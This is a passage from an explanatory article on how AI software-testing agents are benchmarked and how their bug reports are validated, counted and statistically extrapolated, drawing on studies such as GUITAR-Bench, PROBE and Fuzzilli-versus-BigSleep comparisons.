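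The latest version, from October, includes newer models. These are the results for a single attempt:

| System | Reached | Triggered | Reported | Reported, as a share of triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 88.5% | 57.0% | 64% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 94.9% | 86.4% | 54.5% | 63% |
| Opus 5.5 | 89.6% | 82.3% | 47.4% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.9% | 75.6% | 45.3% | 60% |
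| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.8% | 82.3% | 42.5% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.7% | 80.4% | 26.0% | 32% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 68.1% | 54.9% | 7.5% | 14% |

Every system lost more defects at recognition than at reaching or triggering. Claude Code helped DeepSeek a lot here, although it made no clear difference to the same model in GUITAR-Bench. One benchmark is therefore not enough to show how much a harness helps a model.

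Chen and colleagues compared some of the runs in detail to see what a coding harness adds. In one, Opus without a harness reported a display defect on a page that was still loading, while in Claude Code it waited and looked again. In another, Opus without a harness clicked on the wrong post and attributed the error to the app, while in Claude Code it tried again and found that the link worked. The harness didn't prevent every mistake, though. When the task was to install a game, both Opus and DeepSeek checked the list of downloads in Claude Code, but DeepSeek accepted a different download as proof of success, while Opus recognised that it was the wrong one.

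Claude Code with Opus recognised 87% of the defects it triggered in GUITAR-Bench but only 64% in GUITestScape. Layout defects explain part of the difference. Claude Code reported 90.9% of them in GUITAR-Bench and 53.6% in GUITestScape, where a defect can be as minor as two icons that are larger than the others in a list. GUITAR-Bench may have fewer defects this minor, because it includes only defects that a model was able to point out.

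For some agents, extra attempts improved triggering more than recognition. With three attempts, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B's triggering score rose by 15.7 points, while its reporting score rose by 0.6.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding a separate checker, which watches the screen and the agent's actions for defects. The share of defects that UI-TARS-1.5-7B reported rose from 7.5% to 57.0%, and that of a stronger model, Seed-1.8, rose from 40.6% to 71.0%. This suggests that developers can improve recognition without retraining the agent. But the checker normally runs on Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than UI-TARS, so much of the gain may come from Opus. The 57.0% is also slightly more than the share of defects that UI-TARS triggered on its own, so better recognition can't account for all of the improvement.

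### When the agent has to create the state first

The applications in GUITAR-Bench start with data already in them, and GUITestScape sets up the right conditions before each run. This makes reaching a defect easier than it can be in practice. An online shop, for instance, has no refund page to test until somebody places an order.

*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) presents UIExplore-Bench, a benchmark that counts how many different functions of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, are shown to an agent during 2,000 actions. It doesn't involve defects. All links to projects count as one function, so opening a hundred projects doesn't inflate the score. Nica and colleagues divided each result by the average for three people who explored GitLab for an hour, so a score of 100% means the agent found as many functions as those people did on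 average.

They compared several ways of exploring. Breadth-first search opens all the pages linked from the starting page before going further, while depth-first search follows one chain of links as far as it goes. They also built an agent, UIExplore-AlGo, in which GPT-4o suggests goals such as "create a project" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carries them out. The table shows the results for agents that could read the structure of the page. In the second column GitLab is full of projects, in the third it has none, and in the fourth it is a new installation where the agent isn't logged in.

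| Method | Full GitLab | No projects | New installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 89.5% | 30.5% | 5.8% |
| Depth-first search | 15.7% | 21.3% | 2.4% |
| Random clicking | 44.1% | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| UIExplore-AlGo | 80.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% |

In the full GitLab installation, breadth-first search did better than the AI agent. Depth-first search did worse than random clicking, because it soon followed a link into GitLab's very large help section and got stuck there. Following links was almost useless in the new installation, where most functions appear only after someone has created a user and a project. The AI agent could create both, so it did about as well there as in the full installation.

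A tester has to use a function, not just see it, to trigger most interaction defects. In the full GitLab, breadth-first search saw more functions than the AI agent but tried fewer. About 34% of the agent's actions used a function for the first time, compared with 17% of the search's actions.

The models are from 2024, and most results come from a single run. When Nica and colleagues ran their agent three times without access to the page structure, it failed to create a project in one run and did no better than much simpler methods. The human average is also uncertain because it comes from three people, the most experienced of whom found about a fifth more functions than the other two.

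Another approach is to put the application directly into the state a test needs, so the agent doesn't have to navigate there. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this by reading the application's source code and writing a checkpoint, a file much like a saved game. The researchers tested it on 61 tasks in ten programs, including games, the 3D program Blender and the office suite LibreOffice. Each task specifies what to test, so the agent doesn't have to look for anything.

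Agent S3, an existing agent that works only from screenshots, reached the right state in 7.8% of attempts across three models and never completed a task. With a checkpoint, it started in the right state in 36.6% of attempts and completed 10.4%. StatePortal, which also performs the tested action through code instead of the mouse, completed 27.5%. With GPT-6 Astra, the three completion rates were 0%, 14.2% and 30.6% respectively. Reaching the right state can therefore still be a serious obstacle for a current model, even though navigation depth hardly affected the results in GUITAR-Bench.

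More than half of the attempts to create a checkpoint failed to produce the right state, but a good checkpoint is quick to reuse. Peng and colleagues replayed 112 checkpoints a total of 1,361 times without using a model. The median replay took less than half a second, and 98.9% of the replays gave the same result as before.

They also tried StatePortal on 11 real bugs that the projects' own tests had missed. For each bug, they put the faulty and repaired versions into the same state, performed the same action and compared the screens. StatePortal produced a usable pair of screens for eight of the bugs and detected a difference for seven. It also detected a difference in 4 of 26 cases where both screens came from the same version, so some of the seven could be false alarms.

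An agent that jumps to a state never tests the steps it skips, and a checkpoint could create a state that no real user could reach. Peng and colleagues checked that the application kept running normally and, where possible, that it could save and reload the state. These checks make unreachable states less likely but don't rule them out.

### Can a model judge the reports?

Both GUITAR-Bench and GUITestScape use a model to score the agents' reports. If this judge makes mistakes, the recall figures will be wrong.

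The judge in GUITAR-Bench has the easier task of deciding whether a report matches the description of a known defect. Wang and colleagues had two people check 60 of its decisions, including reports that nearly matched and far defects. The two people initially agreed with each other in 56 cases, and the judge agreed with their final verdict in 58. With a sample this small, the judge's true error rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 11%. Errors at that rate could not explain the 30-point gap between Claude Code and the simple harness, but they could reverse the order of DeepSeek and Gemini.

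A repair test gives some further support for the matches. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code the 69 reports that the judge had accepted and asked it to repair the defects. It repaired 67, so most of the reports must have been at least roughly right, although a good programming agent can sometimes find a bug from a vague description.

GUITestScape's judge, GUIJudge, reads a record of everything the agent did and decides whether the agent reached a defect, triggered it and reported it. It uses a list of rules about how the app should behave. For example, closing a dialog should return the user to the previous screen. GUIJudge picks the rule that applies, finds the relevant part of the record and checks whether the app broke the rule. It can therefore accept a defect that nobody had listed in advance.

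Two people labelled a set of real runs without seeing GUIJudge's answers. GUIJudge recognised 97.1% of the detections they accepted. Its combined score for precision and recall (F1) was 94.0%, which implies that about 91% of the detections it accepted were correct, so it accepts slightly too many. Claude Code leads Codex by only 2.5 points on this benchmark, so GUIJudge's errors could affect which one ranks first.

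GUIJudge's accuracy depends on its procedure as well as its model, which is normally Claude Opus 4.6. When Chen and colleagues used the same model as an ordinary judge, without this procedure, it recognised only 60.3% of the correct detections, and 14.7% of those involving layout. They also tested whether GUIJudge accepts agents' reports without supporting evidence. When they kept the reports but removed the part of the record that showed the defect, GUIJudge no longer accepted any of them.

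The rules are a weak point because Chen and colleagues took them from the same bug reports as the defects. Every listed defect therefore has a rule that covers it, but an unlisted one may not. GUIJudge may be less reliable for unlisted defects as a result, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two groups.

StatePortal's visual judge has a different weakness. It reached 96.0% accuracy in its audit, but the reference answers came from other AI models instead of people. If all the models miss the same kind of fault, the audit won't reveal it.

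Even an accurate judge can undercount real bugs if it can only match reports against a fixed list of known defects. Claude Code with Opus submitted 237 reports in GUITAR-Bench, and only 31.2% matched a known defect. Wang and colleagues examined 20 of the unmatched reports and found that 11 described real bugs that were already in the applications, so the true share of correct reports must be considerably higher.

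Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more complete list of bugs for CATTest, their benchmark of 102 AI-generated web applications. People tested the applications first, and AI agents then found many bugs the human testers had missed. The researchers kept running agents and checking their reports until every new report was a duplicate or a false alarm. A list made this way can still lack bugs that neither the people nor the agents could recognise.

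## Counting bugs found in real software

GUITAR-Bench and similar benchmarks contain planted defects, so researchers know in advance what a tester should find. But these defects may not resemble the ones programmers introduce by accident, and developers mostly want to know whether a tester will find unknown bugs in their own programs. Many researchers therefore run AI testers on released software and count the bugs the testers find.

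Released software has no complete list of its bugs, so somebody has to decide whether each report describes wrong behaviour, whether two reports describe the same fault, whether anyone already knew about it, and whether it matters. These decisions can greatly change the total. Google's AI system BigSleep filed 441 reports about one program in six months, but by a stricter count it found 45 vulnerabilities.

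### Six ways to count

| Count | What it includes | What can still inflate or shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports | Everything the tester submits | False alarms and repeats |
| Valid bugs | Reports of behaviour that really is wrong | Several reports of one bug |
| Distinct bugs | Each valid bug once | Bugs that people already knew about |
| New bugs | Distinct bugs that nobody had reported before | Bugs too minor for anyone to care about |
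| Important bugs | Bugs above some level of severity | The choice of who rates the severity |
| Fixed bugs | Bugs that developers have repaired | Developers may not have had time yet |

Two reports describe the same bug if one repair would resolve both. Checking this by hand is slow, so tools usually compare error messages or the functions that were running when the program crashed. This shortcut can count one bug several times or count two bugs as one.

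Researchers have no standard definition of an important bug. Some rely on a project's own security labels, some judge for themselves whether a bug is worth reporting to the developers, and others look at which bugs the developers eventually fixed.

### Fuzzilli and BigSleep

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google uses to look for security bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep uses a language model to review new code changes and write a test case for any bug it finds. Groß works for Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers.

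The comparison is unusually direct because both systems automatically check newly added code in the same program and send their results through the same tool, Clusterfuzz, which files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026.

| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
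| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep leads on the first and third counts, and Fuzzilli leads on the second. BigSleep's early reports included many configuration and integration problems, such as a mechanism that didn't yet block unsafe settings properly. These were legitimate bugs but had little effect on security, so a count of vulnerabilities alone excludes them.

In the last step, Groß counts only actionable reports. A report is actionable if nobody marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one code fix refers to it. About 47% of BigSleep's labelled vulnerabilities met this standard, compared with 21% of Fuzzilli's.

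Removing only the marked duplicates would not have been enough. On May 11, Clusterfuzz filed a Fuzzilli report, assigned it to an engineer, and closed it later the same day because the test case no longer caused a crash. Groß thinks it was most likely a duplicate of another report whose bug developers had just fixed. Clusterfuzz hadn't matched the two reports because their crashes had slightly different signatures. Nobody marked it as a duplicate, but the stricter count excludes it because it has no fix of its own.

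The same rule excludes any real vulnerability that developers hadn't fixed yet. Groß published the figures on October 27, so developers had only about a month to fix bugs reported in late September. He describes the final result as roughly a tie, which is reasonable for a lead of eight. He doesn't rank the systems by cost per bug, because Google hasn't tuned either of them for that.

### How many bugs the two systems share

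Groß gives two figures for the overlap between the systems. The lower one, 25%, is the overlap in the specific bugs they reported during those six months. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that Fuzzilli usually starts on new code within a few hours while BigSleep runs once a day, so developers may fix a bug that one system reports before the other can find it.

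The higher figure, roughly 60%, comes from separate experiments with vulnerabilities that people and tools had reported since 2023. These experiments estimated how much the two systems overlap in what they can find, whether or not both would report it in practice. A developer deciding whether to run both systems may care more about the lower figure.

By either figure, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by one approach but not the other, and Groß recommends using both. Statisticians can also use the overlap between two systems' findings to estimate how many bugs both missed.

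### Checking whether reports are valid

Chrome's developers eventually sort most reports about their own product, but researchers who test many projects at once usually have to judge for themselves whether a report is valid, at least at first. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 100 popular Python packages. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, was told to read the code and documentation and write property-based tests. If a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the test was wrong before it reported a bug.

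The AI system produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50. They judged 28 of the bugs (56%) to be valid, but would have reported only 16 (32% of the sample) to the package's maintainers.

With only 50 reports in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for validity runs from 42% to 70%. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for uncertainty in the reviewers' judgements. Before the two reviewers discussed their disagreements, their kappa was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another pair of reviewers could have reached a noticeably different percentage from the same reports.

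The researchers also excluded the 20% of the 984 reports that Claude had scored lowest before drawing their sample of 50. If none of those contained a valid bug, the share of valid bugs in the whole set would be about 45%.

This affects the cost per bug. The whole run cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Maaz and colleagues divide the cost per report by 56% to get $9.93 per valid bug. The same calculation gives about $17 per bug worth reporting. If none of the lowest-scoring fifth of reports was valid, a valid bug cost about $12. None of these figures includes the time people spent reading the reports.

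Ranking the reports helped a lot. Claude scored them again with improved criteria, and 21 received full marks. Of these, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. A developer who read only those 21 would have seen few false alarms, but only about 2% of the agent's output.

Maintainers sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a bug. Maaz and colleagues first reported five bugs they found particularly interesting. One was in dateutil, a library for handling dates, whose function for calculating Easter returned days that weren't Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was using the older Julian calendar, though they agreed it was confusing. Maintainers accepted fixes for three of the other four bugs, including one in the numerical library NumPy. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz,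 DeVoe and colleagues, describes extensive manual validation before they reported further bugs.

### False alarms in fuzzing

Crashes also need judgement, because they can be false alarms. To fuzz a library, a tester needs a small driver program that turns the fuzzer's data into calls to the library. If the driver misuses the library, the resulting crash is due to a bug in the driver, not the library.

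Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzAgent*, describe a crash in libaom, a video library, that an existing system, PromeFuzz, wrongly classified as a library bug. An AI-written driver set aside memory for one image format but sometimes specified a different one to the library. The library then read past the end of that memory and crashed deep inside its own code.

FuzzAgent uses several AI agents to write drivers, run the fuzzer and investigate crashes. When a program crashes, FuzzAgent examines the values in memory at that moment and looks up the library's rules for using them. Lyu and colleagues compared it with three other systems on 20 C or C++ libraries, and manually checked the crashes that each system classified as library bugs.

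| System | Classified as library bugs | Real library bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |

ProteusFuzz produced by far the most reports but found only four real bugs. These figures exclude recognised duplicates. FuzzAgent's 128 candidates, for example, came from 1,098 crash reports.

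A false-alarm rate also depends on who does the checking. The researchers rejected 20 of FuzzAgent's candidate bugs themselves, which alone would have given a false-alarm rate of 15.6%. They dropped six more after hearing from the maintainers, who have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the remaining 102.

A better model may further reduce the rate of false alarms. FuzzAgent normally ran on DeepSeek V3.2. When the researchers gave GLM-5.2 the 20 false alarms they had caught themselves, it rejected 14. But this test contained no real bugs, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 would also have rejected some of those.

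Checking only selected reports can hide false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* discusses a figure that Anthropic published about its model Mythos. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time. That is a good result for severity, but it doesn't measure how often the model flags correct code. Readers would need the false-alarm rate of its unfiltered output to know that.

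### New bugs and duplicates

A tester can also report a valid bug that somebody else has already reported. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) counted these duplicates separately. They took the agent that Maaz and colleagues had built for Python packages and ran it with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten programs of five kinds, including compilers and databases.

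Of the 180 bug reports filed, maintainers have confirmed 109, rejected 3, and not yet decided on the other 68. Of the 109 confirmed bugs, 44 were duplicates of other people's reports, which leaves 65 new ones. Maintainers have fixed 23 of these.

| Kind of program | Reported | Confirmed | Confirmed and new | Awaiting a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | 50 | 36 | 30 | 13 |
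| Engines that run language models | 66 | 44 | 8 | 21 |
| Databases | 32 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| System software | 18 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Compilers | 14 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The engines that run language models have the most confirmed bugs, but only 8 of their 44 were new. These engines are popular and change quickly, so many other people were probably finding the same bugs. The databases have few confirmed or new bugs so far, but their maintainers haven't yet ruled on most of the reports. If the maintainers accept all of them, the databases will have more new bugs than any other group except the deep learning libraries.

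Whether to count duplicates depends on the purpose. A duplicate adds little for the maintainers, who already knew about the bug. It can still show that the agent can find real bugs, if the earlier report wasn't in the model's training data. Naziri and colleagues therefore counted a duplicate only if the first public report appeared after the model's training data ended. When Opus 5 found a bug that had been reported too early to count, they tried again with Opus 4.8, whose training data ends four months earlier, in January 2026. They counted the bug only if Opus 4.8 also found it and the first report appeared after that model's training data ended.

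The 2% rejection rate can't be compared directly with the 44% of invalid reports in the sample from Maaz and colleagues, because the two figures come from different stages of the work. Naziri and colleagues had a model remove false alarms, then read each remaining candidate themselves and reproduced it on the newest version of the program before filing a report. In a separate part of the study, they sampled 30 of the 627 distinct failures that the agent's tests had produced, before any filtering, and only nine were real bugs. The low rejection rate therefore measures the agent, the filter and the researchers together. It also counts the 68 undecided reports as not rejected, although excluding them raises the rate only to 2.7%.

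Bug counts also depend on which kinds of failure researchers include. On the compilers GCC and Clang, the specialised fuzzer MetaMut found 23 distinct crashes and the agent found four, with none in common. Naziri and colleagues compared only crashes because both tools can detect those. But only 24 of the 180 bugs they reported were crashes, hangs or similar failures, and the rest produced wrong results. For example, replacing text inside an empty string in the database ArangoDB returned a null value instead of an empty string. The developers merged a fix the next day.

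### PROBE: the bugs that maintainers fixed

Maintainers' decisions can also provide a list of bugs in advance. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected bugs that maintainers had fixed over 18 months, then checked whether agents could find them in the code from before the fixes. They built the list in four steps:

1. They took copies of 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on January 1, 2025.
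2. A model went through the 13,254 changes that the projects made up to July 1, 2026. It identified 4,296 that fixed bugs and extracted 4,763 candidate bugs from them.
3. The researchers removed candidates in code that didn't exist yet in January 2025, and had an agent remove bugs that later changes had introduced.
4. They merged duplicates, which left 2,457 bugs.

The agents received the old code without the project's history or internet access, and had to report every bug they could find. A model matched their reports to the list by judging whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. In a check against 67 matches that experts had confirmed, about 99% of the pairs the model accepted were correct, and it found about 98% of the matches.

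Agents reported very little when they had to examine a whole project in one session. GPT-5.6 Luna submitted 65 reports for all 20 projects. About a third matched bugs on the list, but they covered less than 1% of those bugs. When the researchers divided the projects into 740 smaller jobs, each with its own session and background information, Luna submitted 2,774 reports. Its recall rose to 7.6%, but its precision fell from 32% to 7%. Precision in this benchmark therefore depends heavily on how much an agent reports.

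The table shows some of the results for the smaller jobs. Precision here means the share of reports that match a bug on the list.

| Model | Reports | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, highest reasoning effort | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | $164 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
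| GPT-5.4 | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | $655 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |

No model found more than 21% of the bugs, and the models that found more bugs did so mainly by submitting more reports (the correlation between recall and the number of reports was 0.94). More reasoning raised Luna's recall from 5.3% to 17.3% but hardly changed its precision. The researchers didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the newest models may do better.

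The list contains errors. When the researchers checked 100 of its bugs by hand, they rejected 12, for example because the bug wasn't real or was somewhere else in the code. An agent that checked the full list rejected 8.5%, but the agent and the researchers often disagreed about which bugs to reject, so the researchers kept them all. If around a tenth of the entries are wrong, even an agent that found every real bug on the list would have a recall of about 90%.

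### Why a perfect finder would score at most 47%

Most of the reports that didn't match the list still described real bugs. The researchers took 100 reports from each of nine models and had a panel of other models try to demonstrate each bug by running the code. The panel confirmed 96% of the reports that matched the list and 84% of those that didn't. In a blind check of 180 reports, a person agreed with the panel 93% of the time, excluding 49 reports that the person or the panel found inconclusive. If many of the inconclusive reports were false alarms, the true share of valid reports is somewhat lower than 84%.

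The list stops in July 2026, but maintainers will go on fixing bugs that were already in the January 2025 code. An agent that reports one of those bugs today gets no credit and loses precision. To estimate how many there are, Paina and colleagues fitted curves to the rate at which maintainers had fixed the old bugs, then extrapolated. By their estimate, maintainers will have fixed between 5,200 and 5,900 of them within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten.

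Now imagine a perfect finder that reports exactly the bugs that maintainers will eventually fix, with no false alarms. Only 2,457 of its reports would match the current list:

- With 5,200 bugs, its precision would be 2,457 ÷ 5,200 = 47%.
- With 9,400 bugs, its precision would be 2,457 ÷ 9,400 = 26%.

The best precision any agent achieved was 8.1%, less than a third of even the lower figure. The ceiling is uncertain because it is extrapolated from 18 months of data to as much as ten years, but the estimates would have to be badly wrong to close that gap.

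### Unimportant bugs or an incomplete list?

These results could mean that the agents mostly find bugs that are real but too unimportant for anyone to fix. They could also mean that the list leaves out many bugs that deserve fixing, because the maintainers haven't noticed them or haven't had time.

Paina and colleagues lean towards the first reading. Counting all the bugs that maintainers would fix within ten years at the current pace would raise precision from about 7% to only 21–27%. Since about 85% of the reports are valid, more than two thirds of the valid bugs would still be unfixed after a decade.

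The agents also found a different mix of bugs from the one the maintainers fixed. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' reports but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support made up 7.7% of the reports and 18.0% of the fixes. The researchers argue that if maintainers had left bugs unfixed only because they ran out of time, those bugs would be similar in kind to the ones they fixed.

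The agents' findings overlapped much more with one another than with the maintainers' fixes. For a typical kind of bug, two runs of Luna overlapped 6.3 times as much with each other as a run did with the fixes. Another model found a bug on the list 87% of the time if all nine runs of Luna found it, and 5% of the time if none did.

The agents' bugs may still be important despite these differences, because people and agents look for bugs in different ways. Users report a missing feature or a page that looks wrong. The agents in PROBE mostly read code, where a wrong comparison is easier to see. Bugs that someone has to spot in the output made up 3.8% of the maintainers' fixes and 0.7% of the agents' reports. A wrong comparison that silently corrupts a few records could be serious but go unfixed for years because nobody has connected it with the damage.

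The estimate for the next ten years doesn't solve this problem either. It predicts what maintainers will fix if they keep finding bugs as they do now, but they might fix many more if someone reported the bugs to them. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, maintainers had already fixed 23 of the 65 new bugs they confirmed. But those researchers chose carefully what to report, so maintainers might fix a much smaller share of PROBE's thousands of unmatched reports.

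Both readings are probably partly right. PROBE gives good evidence that agents and maintainers find different bugs, but it can't show how much the agents' bugs matter. A more direct test would be to mix a random sample of agents' reports with bugs that maintainers had fixed, remove any sign of where each came from, and ask maintainers of similar projects which ones they would fix.

### Ephyra and the work of fixing bugs

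Companies also publish bug counts for their own tools. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has released a property-based testing library for coding agents. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) reports that the company used the library to find 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems. This total doesn't show how many of the bugs maintainers confirmed, how serious they were, or how many other reports were false alarms. It therefore can't be compared directly with Naziri and colleagues' count of 65 new bugs, which includes only confirmed ones.

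In the personal essay *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, the library's developer, Keles (2026), discusses these difficulties. He reports that he filed more than 500 bugs in a month, after personally checking as many as he could. He and the maintainers discussed whether the behaviour was really a bug only once. That suggests a low false-alarm rate, although maintainers can't dispute a report they haven't looked at yet.

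He is much less sure that the bugs were important. He writes that a bug perhaps didn't matter very much if billions of people had used the program without running into it. He also worries that his reports may have helped delay version 19 of the database PostgreSQL. He still thinks looking for security flaws and silent failures in finished software is worthwhile, but he wants testers to be more selective about what they report and maintainers about what they fix.

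Keles expects bug finding to keep outpacing bug fixing. He could check hundreds of reports in a month because each needed only a short piece of code, the expected result and the actual result. A fix might take one line or several hundred, and a maintainer often has to choose among many possible fixes that affect the rest of the program differently. If Keles is right, the number of fixed bugs will increasingly depend on how much time maintainers have, and a better tester could file many more valid reports without more bugs being fixed.

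## Estimating what the search missed

A tester that reports no more bugs may have found nearly all of them, or it may have stopped early or kept returning to the same parts of the program. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how misleading an empty bug list can be. Its author maintains radare2, an open-source tool for analysing compiled programs, and early in the year had fixed every bug that OpenAI's Daybreak scanner found. In October, Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports, and pancake saw no false alarms among them. Some of those bugs may have been introduced since the earlier scan, but a few months of changes seem unlikely to account for all 372.

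Language models can stop reporting bugs long before they have found them all. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on source files with different numbers of known vulnerabilities. Llama 3.3 found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files that had one each. In files with nine, it found only 46%, although almost everything it reported was correct. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, reports the same pattern in a benchmark of 20,000 files. Llama 3.3 is an old model, but a developer reading its short, accurate lists would have had no sign that more than half of the bugs were missing.

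Statistical methods can estimate how much a search has missed. They work best when the tests are random, so applying them to AI agents takes some care.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n tests, choosing each input at random and independently of the others, and none of them fails. If a random test fails with probability p, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three finds the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

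- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 tests without a failure, it is below about 1%. Showing that a program fails less than once in a million tests takes about three million tests without a failure.

Software with a low failure rate can still have bugs. Take the shipping function that wrongly charges 5 for an order of exactly 50. If the tester picks whole-number totals between 1 and 10,000 at random, only one total in 10,000 exposes the bug, and 300 tests have a 97% chance of missing it. The 1% limit is correct for those random totals, but customers may add items until they reach exactly 50, and they would then hit the bug much more often than the tester did.

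The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure, and AI agents often don't.

### Good-Turing estimation

The rule of three uses only the number of tests. A tester who also records what each test did can estimate how likely the next one is to show something new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this method while working on the German navy's Enigma codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch is from a species they haven't seen.

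Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these ecological methods to software testing. A test input corresponds to an animal, and the behaviour it causes corresponds to the species. Depending on the purpose, a behaviour could be a path through the code or a crash at a particular place. The estimate is:

- Chance that the next test shows something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ number of tests.

To see why, suppose a test picked at random had come last. It would have shown something new only if no other test had caused the same behaviour. The chance of picking such a test is the number of behaviours seen exactly once divided by the number of tests, and the next test should have about the same chance of showing something new.

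Suppose 10,000 random inputs take 400 different paths through a program, and 20 of those paths appear only once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%. The tester can expect roughly one new path in the next 500 inputs.

Böhme also uses the method to estimate residual risk, which is the chance that the next test exposes a bug when none has so far. A first failure would be a new behaviour, so the residual risk can't be higher than the chance of a new behaviour. In the example, that gives an upper limit of about 0.2%. The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit for the same 10,000 tests, 0.03%, so Good-Turing isn't always the better choice when nothing has failed.

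The Good-Turing estimate still works after the tester has found some bugs, unlike the rule of three. If the 10,000 tests had exposed 12 bugs, three of them in only one test each, the chance that the next test would expose a thirteenth would be about 0.03%.

Researchers often count only newly covered code as a new behaviour, because it is easy to measure. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) treats the chance of covering new code as an upper limit on the residual risk. This limit holds if exposing a new bug also means running new code. It can fail for bugs like the one at exactly 50, since tests with other totals may already have run every line of the function.

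### How accurate the estimates are for fuzzers

Böhme tested the approach by running the fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as AFL ran more tests. This was encouraging because AFL's inputs aren't independent of each other. AFL makes new inputs by changing earlier ones that reached new code.

A later paper, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found, however, that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially understate the residual risk for greybox fuzzers. The estimators assume that the chance of finding a bug stays the same, but it rises as the fuzzer collects inputs that come closer to that bug. An engineer who trusts these estimators might stop the fuzzer when it still needs to run orders of magnitude longer.

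Counting code can also make the estimate too high. Suppose one input out of 10,000 enters a function that no other input reached, and runs 40 new statements. Each of those statements counts as seen once, so the formula gives 40 ÷ 10,000, although all 40 came from a single input. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* addresses this problem. An engineer who ignores the problem may keep the fuzzer running long after there is little left to find.

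Researchers have also used ecological methods to estimate how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. These estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true answer for a large program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for testing twelve estimators. One part uses generated programs with a known amount of unreachable code. The other uses 32 real programs and divides the same fuzzing run in different ways, such as into 15-minute or 60-minute intervals. An estimator whose answers vary a lot with the interval length is probably unreliable, because the length shouldn't matter.

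### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of bugs from the overlap between two searches. Suppose the first search finds 40 bugs, the second finds 30, and 20 bugs turn up in both. The first search found two thirds of the second search's bugs. If the searches are independent, the first search probably found about two thirds of all the bugs, so there are about 60 in total. The searches found 50 different bugs between them, which leaves about 10 that both missed.

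In general, if the searches find a and b bugs and have m in common, the estimated total is:

- Total ≈ a × b ÷ m.

Software engineers have used this method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's review as a separate search. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes a weakness of the early work: nobody knew the true number of defects in the 13 review sessions it covered.

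The two searches have to be independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to find a bug whether or not the first found it. Two runs of the same search can be completely dependent. Snyk, a company that sells security tools, points out that traditional code scanners give the same results every time. If a scanner finds the same 40 bugs in two runs, the formula gives a total of 40 × 40 ÷ 40 = 40, however many bugs the scanner missed.

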